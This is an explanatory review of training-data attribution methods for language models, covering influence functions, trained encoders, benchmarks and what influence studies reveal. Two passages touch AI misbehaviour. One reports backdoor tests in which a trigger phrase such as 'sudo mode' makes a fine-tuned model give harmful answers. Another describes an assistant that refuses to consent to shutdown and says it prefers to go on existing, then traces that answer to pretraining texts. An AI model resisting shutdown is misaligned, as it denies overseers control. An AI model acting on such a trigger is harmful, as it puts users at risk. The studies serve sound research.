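Larger models need more computation for each gradient, so one way to reduce the work is to calculate scores with a smaller model. A model with half a billion parameters would need a sixteenth of the computation of one with 8 billion. Grosse and colleagues had to do something similar. Many of their queries were answers from an AI assistant built on a model larger than any of the four they analysed, and they aren't sure how far their conclusions apply to the full-sized model. Their caution is reasonable, since the influential texts they found varied considerably with model size, and a small model may learn to give the same answer from different texts than a large one does.

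Another option is to compress the index further. LoRIF, a method from 2026, stores each projected gradient matrix as a few pairs of vectors. A 64 × 64 matrix has 4,096 numbers, and a single pair has 128. The smaller index takes less storage and is faster to search, but it loses whatever the pairs don't capture, and computing the gradients takes as long as before.

Training a separate, small network to predict influence saves the most computation. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe AirRep, a text encoder that turns each example into 384 numbers. To train it, they fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters 10,000 times, each time on a different set of 1,000 examples, and recorded its loss on other examples. AirRep learned to predict which of two training sets would give the lower loss on a given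 example. They ignored pairs of sets with almost equal losses, because randomness in training could easily have reversed their order.

On four instruction datasets that it hadn't seen, AirRep's average rank correlation with the results of retraining was 0.262, compared with 0.185 for the best version of LoGra. AirRep was also about 80 times as fast and used 48 times less storage. Part of its higher correlation comes from giving more weight to the examples most relevant to the query when it scores a group, whereas LoGra adds up individual scores. Without this weighting, AirRep's correlation was 0.198, only a little better than LoGra's.

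Sun and colleagues report that AirRep, when retrained from scratch for a new task, catches up with a smaller version of LoGra at about 475,000 examples, when each has used 5.6 hours on one graphics processor. After 24 hours, AirRep can process more than 100 million examples, compared with about 2 million for LoGra.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) uses gradients instead of retraining. It trains an encoder to reproduce the cosines between the gradients of a sample of texts. It uses only the gradients of LoRA adapters, small extra matrices that developers can train in place of a model's own weights. For a target model with 4 billion parameters, Influcoder was 35 times as fast as LoGra, and still 18 times as fast when LoGra used a model with 1.7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the target.

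In one test, each method had to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000, using the gradients of a model with 1 billion parameters. On a measure where 1 is perfect, Influcoder scored 0.646 and LESS, an established method that also uses LoRA gradients, scored 0.659. LESS took 80 minutes, while Influcoder took 2 minutes plus 4 minutes of setup. In a second version of the test, Influcoder scored 0.714 and LESS scored 0.758. When the task was to find texts stating a particular fact, Influcoder's top 50 results included 46.0 percent of them, compared with 49.9 percent for LESS.

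Both encoders are less reliable on texts unlike those they were trained on. Kachler and colleagues report that Influcoder's accuracy drops significantly on such data. Sun and colleagues found that AirRep was worse at matching safe and unsafe conversations than the encoder it started from, probably because its training data contained nothing harmful. Influcoder also imitates a gradient score that leaves out the curvature, so even a perfect imitation would repeat that score's errors. AirRep avoids this problem by learning from the actual results of training, but this requires many training runs.

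AirRep could greatly reduce the storage and computation needed to search a pretraining corpus. At two bytes per number, its vectors for C4 would fill 280 gigabytes. The encoder has about 30 million parameters and needs only a forward pass, so encoding ten trillion tokens would take less than a tenth of the computation of TrackStar's pass over C4. But Sun and colleagues tested AirRep only on fine-tuning, where a model trains on a thousand examples at a time. Nobody can produce 10,000 labelled examples by repeatedly pretraining models on trillions of tokens, so an encoder for that setting would have to learn from much smaller runs or from gradient scores that may be wrong.

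### Data and weights that outsiders don't have

Even with unlimited computing power, a gradient method needs the model's weights and training texts. The developer has both, but outsiders seldom do. If a company offers a model only as an online service, nobody else can calculate a gradient for it.

If a model's weights are published but its training data is not, a researcher can calculate scores for any text, such as the passages in C4, but cannot know whether the model was trained on it. A high score would suggest that training on the passage now would make the answer more likely, but it would not show where the answer came from.

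Methods that follow the training process also need intermediate checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues point out that only the final checkpoints are public for Llama and Qwen, two widely used open-weight model families. Outsiders can therefore use MAGIC and SOURCE on these models only for fine-tuning they do themselves. OLMo, whose training data are public, is one of the few model families where an outsider could look for the pretraining texts behind an answer.

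## Do the highest-scoring examples really matter?

A list of influential texts can look plausible even if the scores behind it are wrong. Retraining the model without each text in turn would take far too many runs, so researchers use tests that need less computation. These tests measure different things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### What the tests measure

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the linear datamodeling score, which compares predicted and actual losses after a model is retrained without random groups of texts. The prediction for each run is the sum of the influence scores of the texts left out. For example, if four texts, a, b, c and d, have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the prediction for a run without a and d is 0.3.

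| Texts removed | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| a and c | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| b and c | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| c and d | −0.1 | 0.05 |

The method predicted that removing a and b would raise the loss most, but removing a and c raised it slightly more. The rest of the order is right, so the correlation is 0.8. Removing a and b raised the loss by much less than predicted, but the size of that error doesn't affect the correlation, which only compares ranks.

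A real test averages over many queries and needs far more runs. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, say it takes hundreds, which they consider infeasible for larger language models. Even a good result doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked text is the right one, because each random group contains many texts and one badly wrong score hardly changes a group's total score.

To test whether the highest-scoring texts matter, researchers remove them together, retrain the model, and check whether the behaviour weakens more than it does after removing the same number of random texts. A clear difference shows that the group mattered. If there is no difference, the scores may be wrong, or the model may learn the same behaviour from the remaining data.

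Neither test is practical for a large pretrained model, so Chang and colleagues used a single extra training step, which they call a tail-patch step. This method may understate the importance of a text whose content the model learned early in training.

The test that uses the least compute requires no retraining. Researchers take training texts with a known property, such as stating a fact or containing a harmful answer, and count how many of them get high scores. This assumes that the model learned the behaviour from those texts. If it learned it from other texts, an accurate method will fail the test.

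### Finding facts among 19.6 million sentences

When Chang and colleagues searched C4, BM25 found more texts that state a given fact, but the texts TrackStar found helped the model more. The table shows the same pattern for their 5,415 facts and 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. On average, only 2.5 of those sentences state each fact.

The mean reciprocal rank measures how high the first correct sentence appears. A query scores 1 if that sentence is first, 1/2 if it is second and 1/4 if it is fourth, and these scores are averaged over all queries. Gecko is a separate model that turns texts into vectors so that a program can compare their meanings.

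| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Correct sentence in top ten (percent) | Rise in probability after one step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3 | 0.41 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4 | 0.31 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 11.4 | 0.35 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 35.8 | 0.65 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6 | 0.90 |

Earlier studies tested TRAK with only 300 distractors (wrong candidates) per fact. When Chang and colleagues repeated that test, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, but it fell to 0.001 when they used all 19.6 million sentences. A small set of candidates can hide a lot of noise, because a method that ranks the right sentence above 99 percent of the others would put it about fourth among 300 but about 196,000th among 19.6 million. Chang and colleagues attribute TRAK's poor result mostly to its unscaled gradients and to the quantity it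 differentiates, which it computes for a whole text at once instead of token by token.

Scaling every gradient to the same length quadrupled the mean reciprocal rank and nearly doubled the rise in probability, compared with the plain dot product. The second improvement is surprising, because a text with a long gradient should change the model more in a single training step. Chang and colleagues conclude that the scaling mainly removes noise.

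Chang and colleagues suggest that TrackStar's top results state the fact more often for larger models because more capable models rely more on texts that contain the facts. The result may also partly reflect how many facts each model knew. The three models, with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, answered 16.3, 28.0 and 32.4 percent of the full set of fact prompts correctly. If a model never learned a fact, we would not expect the sentence stating it to have a high influence on the answer.

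The kind of passage TrackStar retrieved from C4 depended on how common the fact was. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40 percent of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40 percent matched at least part of one of the names. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts, such as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died.

The share of passages stating the fact fell again for facts that appear more than 10,000 times. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts so early that their gradients were small by the end of training. Influence scores computed from the finished model may therefore be least informative about the facts it learned best.

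They also traced the wrong answers that the 8-billion-parameter model gave to 1,592 of the queries. For 28.5 percent of these, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, often because the answer was also true. For example, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model answered "actor". In another case, the model gave English as the language of "Présent", which is French. One of the top passages repeated a website's notice that an entry "is only available in" various languages, always including English. The repetition may have made "English" a more likely answer to any question about language, or it may only have inflated the passage's score.

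### Training again without the property

A labelled sentence may state a fact without being the reason the model knows it. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore trained their GPT-2-type models in pairs, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that carry a certain property. They then calculated influence only for queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

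This worked well for grammar. One of the four constructions tested involves words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). The largest model trained on all the text preferred the correct sentence in 86 percent of pairs. Without the relevant sentences, the figure fell to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that names both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences naming only one of them, unless that name was very common. In a model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. Of the about 660 facts the full model knew, only 261 depended on the removed sentences. The filtered model still got the rest right, perhaps by combining other clues or because the filter missed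 some alternative names.

Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by its influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus its influence on a wrong alternative, such as "The boy hurt herself". The table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, for the best influence method.

| Property | Best influence method | BM25 in comparison |
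|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | up to 86 percent | worse |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51 percent | about the same |
| Words that need a negation | up to 51 percent | worse |
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 30 percent | 100 percent |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | up to 35 percent | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26 percent | worse |

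BM25's perfect result for reflexives probably comes from the test's design. The two versions differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other amounts to a search for "himself". The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. When the pair is "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the search is just for "France", and any sentence about France scores as well as one that also mentions Paris.

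A user who wants to explain an ordinary output has no such pair of sentences. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training examples by their influence on the correct sentence alone, the results were similar to those from the pair for facts, "there" sentences and questions. For reflexives and words that need a negation, this ranking was not enough to find the relevant training sentences.

Many of the highest-ranked sentences without the property were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to use "himself" after "the boy". Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent named only one of the two entities, and 19 percent named both. Sentences with one name are far more common, and they may teach the model which answers are likely in general. But 22 percent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos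 Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to the scaling of gradients to equal length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. TrackStar needs the same scaling to keep long, irrelevant passages out of its results.

Sindlinger and colleagues studied versions of GPT-2 small and medium, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. They used one random seed and searched a sample of 5 million sentences, plus the relevant sentences for each fact. A larger model, or even a second run of the same model, might produce different rankings.

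### When simple similarity does better

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest criticism in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small datasets where they knew which examples should matter. They trained only LoRA adapters, not the models' own weights.

In one test, they mixed harmful answers with ordinary ones, asked the fine-tuned model a harmful question, and checked whether the top-ranked training example was harmful. In another, the top example had to belong to the same class as the query, such as the same emotion or the same kind of arithmetic problem. The last test used backdoors, in which a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode" makes a model give harmful answers, and the top example had to contain the same trigger as the query.

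The table gives the percentage of Llama 2 queries for which the top example was of the right kind. DataInf is a fast approximation of influence functions, designed for LoRA. Activation similarity compares the model's internal vectors and uses no gradients.

| Test | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 50 percent of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
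| Harmful answers, 25 percent | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful answers, 8 percent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Changes to grammar | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

When harmful answers made up 8 percent of the data, picking an example at random would have done at least as well as any of the influence methods. For a question about insider trading, DataInf gave the highest score to advice on recycling paper. Activation similarity did worse further down its ranking. On Mistral with 8 percent harmful data, its top example was harmful for 96 percent of queries, but its top 20 contained only 16 percent of the 20 harmful examples.

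Li and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is error in the inverse Hessian. They argue that a LoRA model's Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, so after damping its inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the method reduces to comparing gradients. LiSSA and the gradient dot product give similar results, which fits this explanation. But a few directions with curvature well above the damping could change the ranking considerably if the gradients mostly lie along them.

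Another proposed cause is that fine-tuning doesn't clearly converge, so researchers can't be sure which checkpoint to use. In Li and colleagues' tests, the influence methods' accuracy stayed low and unstable throughout training, while activation similarity worked consistently.

Li and colleagues consider the definition of influence the most fundamental cause, because a change in the parameters may not correspond to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples and on harmful ones moved the parameters equally far, by 0.13, but the harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests by 90.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the harmless ones. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because they multiply the shift by the query's gradient, so a shift of the same length can have a large or small effect depending on its direction.

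The most influential example may belong to a different class from the query, as in Hanawa and colleagues' same-class test. This objection is weaker for the harmful answers. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples alone left the success rate of harmful requests at 0.5 percent, while adding the 20 harmful examples raised it to 90.5 percent. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, although removing any one of them might have changed little.

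The results also apply less broadly to influence methods than the title implies, because Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC or full fine-tuning. The next benchmark suggests that using a dot product instead of a cosine may explain some of the failures.

### DATE-LM's practical tasks

Jiao and colleagues tested attribution methods on tasks that developers might use them for. In one task, each method had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. They then made the task harder by adding safe refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. The table shows average results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on a measure where 1 means every unsafe example ranks above all the others. WildGuard is a classifier trained to recognize unsafe text, and LESS compares gradients after adjusting them as the Adam optimizer would.

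| Method | Without safe refusals | With safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The cosine did better than the dot product, as it had in Chang and colleagues' study, even when EK-FAC's curvature correction was added to the dot product. All the attribution methods got much worse when the data included safe refusals, many of which they ranked as unsafe, but the classifier was hardly affected. Activation similarity had the same problem as the attribution methods, so its success in Li and colleagues' tests may have depended on harmful and harmless examples looking very different.

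In a fact-tracing test, Jiao and colleagues tried to remove the advantage that keyword search gets from matching names. They replaced names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so the texts taught a consistent false fact. With the same Llama model, the top 50 results then contained 24 percent of the supporting texts for BM25, 55 percent for activation similarity and 58 percent for the gradient cosine. BM25's lead in Chang and colleagues' test therefore seems to depend on the query and the text sharing names.

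Attribution did little to help choose training data. For a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, random selection gave an average benchmark accuracy of 49.8 percent at the later of two training stages. Selection by gradient cosine gave 50.3 percent but took 11 times the computation, and a simple classifier for educational text reached 50.6 percent. In fine-tuning, both gradient cosine and LESS did worse than the average of three random selections on all three target benchmarks.

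Jiao and colleagues also report that deleting the 30 examples LESS ranked as most unsafe made the retrained model safer. In their fact-tracing task, removing the texts that attribution methods identified changed the model's factual answers more than other removals did.

### How far the methods agree

If all these methods measured the same influence with different amounts of noise, they should rank training examples similarly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, vectors from a separate text-embedding model, or shared words.

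Methods from different families mostly disagreed, and the correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two training texts another method would rank higher, a task where guessing is 50 percent accurate. The predictions were consistently more than 75 percent accurate only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, only the word-overlap and embedding methods predicted each other with more than 65 percent accuracy.

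Some gradient methods predicted each other's pairwise choices well even though their full rankings were barely correlated. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the methods agree about individual pairs of texts but not about the whole dataset. But the prediction test fits a new model for each query, and that model can reverse the order, so two exactly opposite rankings would score 100 percent. High predictability with almost no average correlation could therefore mean that two methods agree on some queries and rank the texts in opposite orders on others.

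Schoenegger and Roth didn't compare the rankings with retraining, so their study doesn't show which family is right. But it casts doubt on the practice of narrowing a corpus by keyword search before calculating influence. They recommend using a method that takes little compute as a filter only for methods in the same family.

### Removing examples and rewriting them

Removing the highest-scoring examples may do very little. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported using several standard attribution methods to filter the fine-tuning data of OLMo models. Most of the behaviours they targeted, such as using bold text or presenting both sides of an issue, hardly changed after retraining. A commenter on their post tried a quick replication and found that removing the bold formatting from the right examples did help, but couldn't reproduce the original difference between the models, so the question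 is still open.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that such results confuse whether a method picked the right examples with whether removing them is an effective way to change the model. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. One high-scoring example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a refusal.

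Luo and colleagues selected 2.5 percent of the data in this way and retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, with the data in the same order. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the answers worked much better. The models declined questions more often when the new answers declined them, and less often when the new answers were direct. Rewriting the same number of random examples had a smaller effect.

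They repeated this for refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. The table shows two of the safety benchmarks, where higher numbers are better. The selected examples are those whose original answers were estimated to contribute most to refusing.

| Change to the examples | Examples | WJB-Harmful | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| New answers that refuse | selected | 0.880 | 0.859 |
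| New answers that refuse | random | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| New answers that comply | selected | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| New answers that comply | random | 0.346 | 0.631 |
| Double weight | selected | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Deletion | selected | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Deletion | random | 0.763 | 0.806 |

Selecting examples clearly helps in some comparisons. Replacing selected answers with compliant ones lowered the HarmBench score by 0.425, while replacing random answers lowered it by only 0.210. On WJB-Harmful, however, replacing random answers lowered the score almost as much, so most of the effect there came from the new answers. Replacing the selected answers with refusals improved safety, but it also lowered the score on XSTest, which penalizes refusing harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

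An influence score estimates what would happen if the original answer had more or less weight, so rewriting that answer doesn't test the score. These estimates were mostly wrong here. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and use the scores only to choose where to intervene. A question about Alice's social security number can be a good place to teach a model to decline, even if the model didn't learn to decline from that example.

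### Ranking groups and blaming single texts

These results support using influence scores to narrow a large fine-tuning dataset to a group of examples that someone can then test. A developer who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour could edit or delete the highest-scoring few percent and retrain. A second run, with the same number of random examples edited or deleted instead, would show whether the selection made any difference. Activation similarity or a trained classifier is worth trying first, because both need less computation and often worked as well or better. Gradient methods are more useful when the developer wants to know which texts would change the model, as in the tail-patch test.

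Much less evidence supports naming a single pretraining text as the reason for an output. Chang and colleagues' tail-patch result, a rise of 2.11 percentage points, is an average over ten texts per query and thousands of queries, so many of those texts may have had no effect. Sindlinger and colleagues verified that the model needed the sentences they removed, but they removed them in groups. Neither study tested whether removing only the top-ranked text before training would have changed the model's answer.

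This matters if money or blame depends on the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong scores could lead to unfair payments to authors or to unjustified accusations. The families of methods also disagree so much that, as Schoenegger and Roth point out, someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

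## What influence studies have found about language models

Influence scores are weak evidence about any single pretraining text, but researchers have used them to study which kinds of text contribute to an answer. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues did this for four pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest was far smaller than the best models at the time. Most of the results below come from their scan of at least 10 million sequences, a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

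### Many small contributions

A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a text to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. A score of 0.1 would multiply it by only about 1.1. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no text scored above 1 for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. They conclude that the model learned these answers from many texts together, because a handful of such small increases couldn't account for them.

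Training sequences differ greatly in influence. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query. But 1 percent of even 5 million sequences is 50,000, and for most queries a large part of the influence came from the rest. Grosse and colleagues suspect that this measure understates the concentration. It leaves out negative scores, so random noise adds to the total instead of canceling out.

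They also checked whether the method could find a known source. For each of six famous passages, the top texts contained the passage itself. The top text for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the one for the first line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, perhaps because the training data contain so many copies of that line. They found no copied sentences in the AI assistant's ordinary answers.

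### An assistant that doesn't want to be shut down

In one query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would prefer to continue existing and learning.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the query but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. One describes Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another argues that an Israeli government without a majority has "no right to continue existing".

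The most influential text for the 52-billion-parameter model was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind. Hal says it enjoys working with people and asks why they can't stay. The second describes a man dying of thirst in the desert, face to face with a snake. Another text, from a separate search of texts preselected by keywords, is a monologue in which a chronically ill person's body parts argue with each other.

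The scores and the small overlap in wording were measured, but the common theme, a wish to go on living, comes from reading the texts. The Hal scene is also a conversation with a machine and, like the assistant's answer, contains the words "I enjoy", so its score might have little to do with survival. Recalculating the score after rewriting the scene so that Hal is happy to be left behind would help to separate these explanations.

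Grosse and colleagues also set aside texts whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such texts are errors or real influences. Removing them may make the list look more thematic than the full one. However, they applied the same rule to the small model, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between the two models.

They take the results as support for the idea that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions in its training data, and as weak evidence against sophisticated planning. The evidence is weak because, if the model had learned to plan from a great many texts, none of them would necessarily rank at the top of the list. The scores also cover only pretraining, so they may help explain how such a response became possible, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it.

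### More abstract matches in larger models

The same contrast appeared for other queries. The table shows examples that Grosse and colleagues print, with their scores.

| Query | Text for the 810-million model | Score | Text for the 52-billion model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should an AI trade some harmlessness for helpfulness? | Argument about parody, with the phrase "race to the bottom" | 0.681 | How to design an AI agent's objectives | 0.126 |
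| Word problem about selling clips | Lawsuit over clips in an elevator shaft | 0.411 | Puzzle about the average number of friends | 0.081 |
| Binary search code with disguised names | Repeated letters A, B and C | 0.149 | Binary search in Java | 0.015 |
| Plan for making many paperclips | The word "paper" repeated | 0.910 | Risks of self-aware machines | 0.075 |
| How economists measure inflation | Lesson naming the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | Economics quiz naming the same index | 0.055 |

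These examples are illustrations, and for the clips, code and paperclips queries, the text shown for the large model was not the highest-ranked one. Grosse and colleagues checked their own reading by asking crowdworkers to interpret the top texts for seven queries, and the workers found most of the texts relevant. The large model's examples have lower scores in every row, so a text can look like a much better explanation and still contribute less.

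The last row shows little change in the kind of text. For simple facts, the top 100 texts often contained the necessary information at every model size. This may explain why the evidence for increasing abstraction seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as models grew. They tested only facts, while that evidence comes mostly from role-play, mathematics and code.

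Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recalculated the influence scores. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size. Two queries are too few to show how general the effect is.

The researchers also divided each influence score among the model's layers. Averaged over 50 queries, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. But influence on simple facts and quotations was concentrated in the upper layers, and influence on mathematics, code and translation in the middle ones. When they counted only the middle third of the layers for the inflation query, the highest-scoring text discussed trade deficits, consumer confidence and house prices without naming the Consumer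 Price Index. The calculation leaves out the attention layers and the curvature between layers, so it doesn't fully establish where the model stores information.

### Reversing the order of a sentence

Grosse and colleagues noticed that in the most influential training texts for "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the office always came before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote sentences about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They then calculated how much each sentence would influence the model's prediction of the name.

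Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the words about the presidency didn't change it further, so the little that remained seemed to come from the name alone. Translation showed the same effect. A text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for a query in that order. With the Mandarin first, it scored 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin sentences alone.

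Their explanation is that a model's lower layers represent the words it has already read, and its upper layers form detailed predictions. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" would change how the lower layers represent the name, but the query requires the upper layers to predict it.

This is better evidence than reading a list of top texts because Grosse and colleagues changed one thing at a time. But they didn't train the model on these sentences. The scores describe small changes around the finished model, and real training might connect the two orders in a way that influence functions can't detect.

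### Looking up facts and learning procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models solve simple mathematics problems by retrieving answers they have seen. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and sampled 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) from throughout pretraining. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and calculated the slopes of lines. The larger model calculated the same slopes and solved linear equations.

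Ruis and colleagues found that if a document influenced the answer to one reasoning question, it often had a similar influence on other questions of the same kind. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. The correlation also mostly disappeared for questions that looked similar to the reasoning ones but required no reasoning, although some of the correlation did seem to come from the way the models formatted their steps. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

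They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions for which they found one.

| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55 | 7.4 |
| 35 billion parameters | 30 | 0 |

For the slope questions, the most influential documents often explained how to calculate a slope. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. Documents giving the method as code or a formula appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models learn general procedures from such documents and apply them to new numbers.

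Ruis and colleagues also describe the opposite possibility, that the models might rely on rare documents containing the worked answers, which a sample of 2.5 billion tokens could easily miss. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to many reasoning steps that were not among the influential documents. However, when they searched part of the sample, they found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions and a complete answer for only one. For slopes and equations, they found three steps in total. The absence of complete answers from the top 500 documents is therefore weaker evidence for their interpretation than it seems. The correlations and the documents about slopes are stronger evidence.

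In the larger model that Ruis and colleagues studied, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning questions than for factual ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that reasoning draws on a wider range of documents. They suggest the reason may be that a model needs to see a fact many times to memorize it, but the result could also be noise. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question.

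*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a model first on abstract, structured data improved its later pretraining on language, code and mathematics. This supports the idea that procedures can transfer, but it doesn't replicate the study by Ruis and colleagues, who looked at ordinary pretraining documents. Ruis and colleagues also left out the fine-tuning data, even though fine-tuned models wrote the answers. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* studies that stage, using influence functions to trace mathematical and coding ability to individual examples, sequences and tokens.

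### Learning grammar from indirect evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues had removed sentences that contain a grammatical construction and checked whether influence scores could find them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues asked which other sentences help a model learn a construction. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena, including one where the model has to prefer "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" to the same sentence with "herself". Direct evidence is a sentence with a similar relative clause and a reflexive pronoun. Indirect evidence might be "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", where the pronoun also has to agree with a subject that isn't the nearest noun.

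One study trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and calculated the influence of every sentence. For each phenomenon it examined, it filtered out the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, and retrained the models with the same starting parameters and data order. For comparison, it removed the same number of random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

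Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more in every case. Averaged over the five models, the extra drop was between 3.2 and 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores generally reduced accuracy much less. The effect was specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3. Dai and colleagues retrained 270 models for these tests. Including the five original models, training took about 5,700 GPU-hours, while calculating the influence scores took 190 on less powerful processors.

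These results show that the selected sentences mattered as a group. It is less certain that they were indirect evidence. One of the examples, "It is not positioned to compete with those products", contains the agreement between "those" and a plural noun that the test measures. It passed the filter only because "products" wasn't on the filter's word list. Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample by hand to see how often the filters missed direct evidence.

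In one of the largest drops, accuracy on sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized" fell from 55.4 to 6.3 percent. A model that had only lost its evidence would guess and score around 50 percent. These models consistently preferred the wrong sentence, perhaps because Dai and colleagues had removed the texts that favoured the right one and kept those that favoured the alternative. Such a drop shows that the removed texts affected the models' preference, but not that the models had ever learned the rule.

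### What a short list leaves out

Dai and colleagues also calculated how much of the highest-ranked text was direct evidence at different cutoffs. The table gives the percentages for four phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Top 10,000 | Top 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 90.0 | 60.9 | 31.1 | 14.9 |
| Words that need a negation | 67.8 | 41.5 | 13.5 | 5.7 |
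| Agreement across a relative clause | 66.2 | 54.3 | 32.3 | 15.1 |
| Superlative quantifiers ("at least") | 9.2 | 12.4 | 20.4 | 15.6 |

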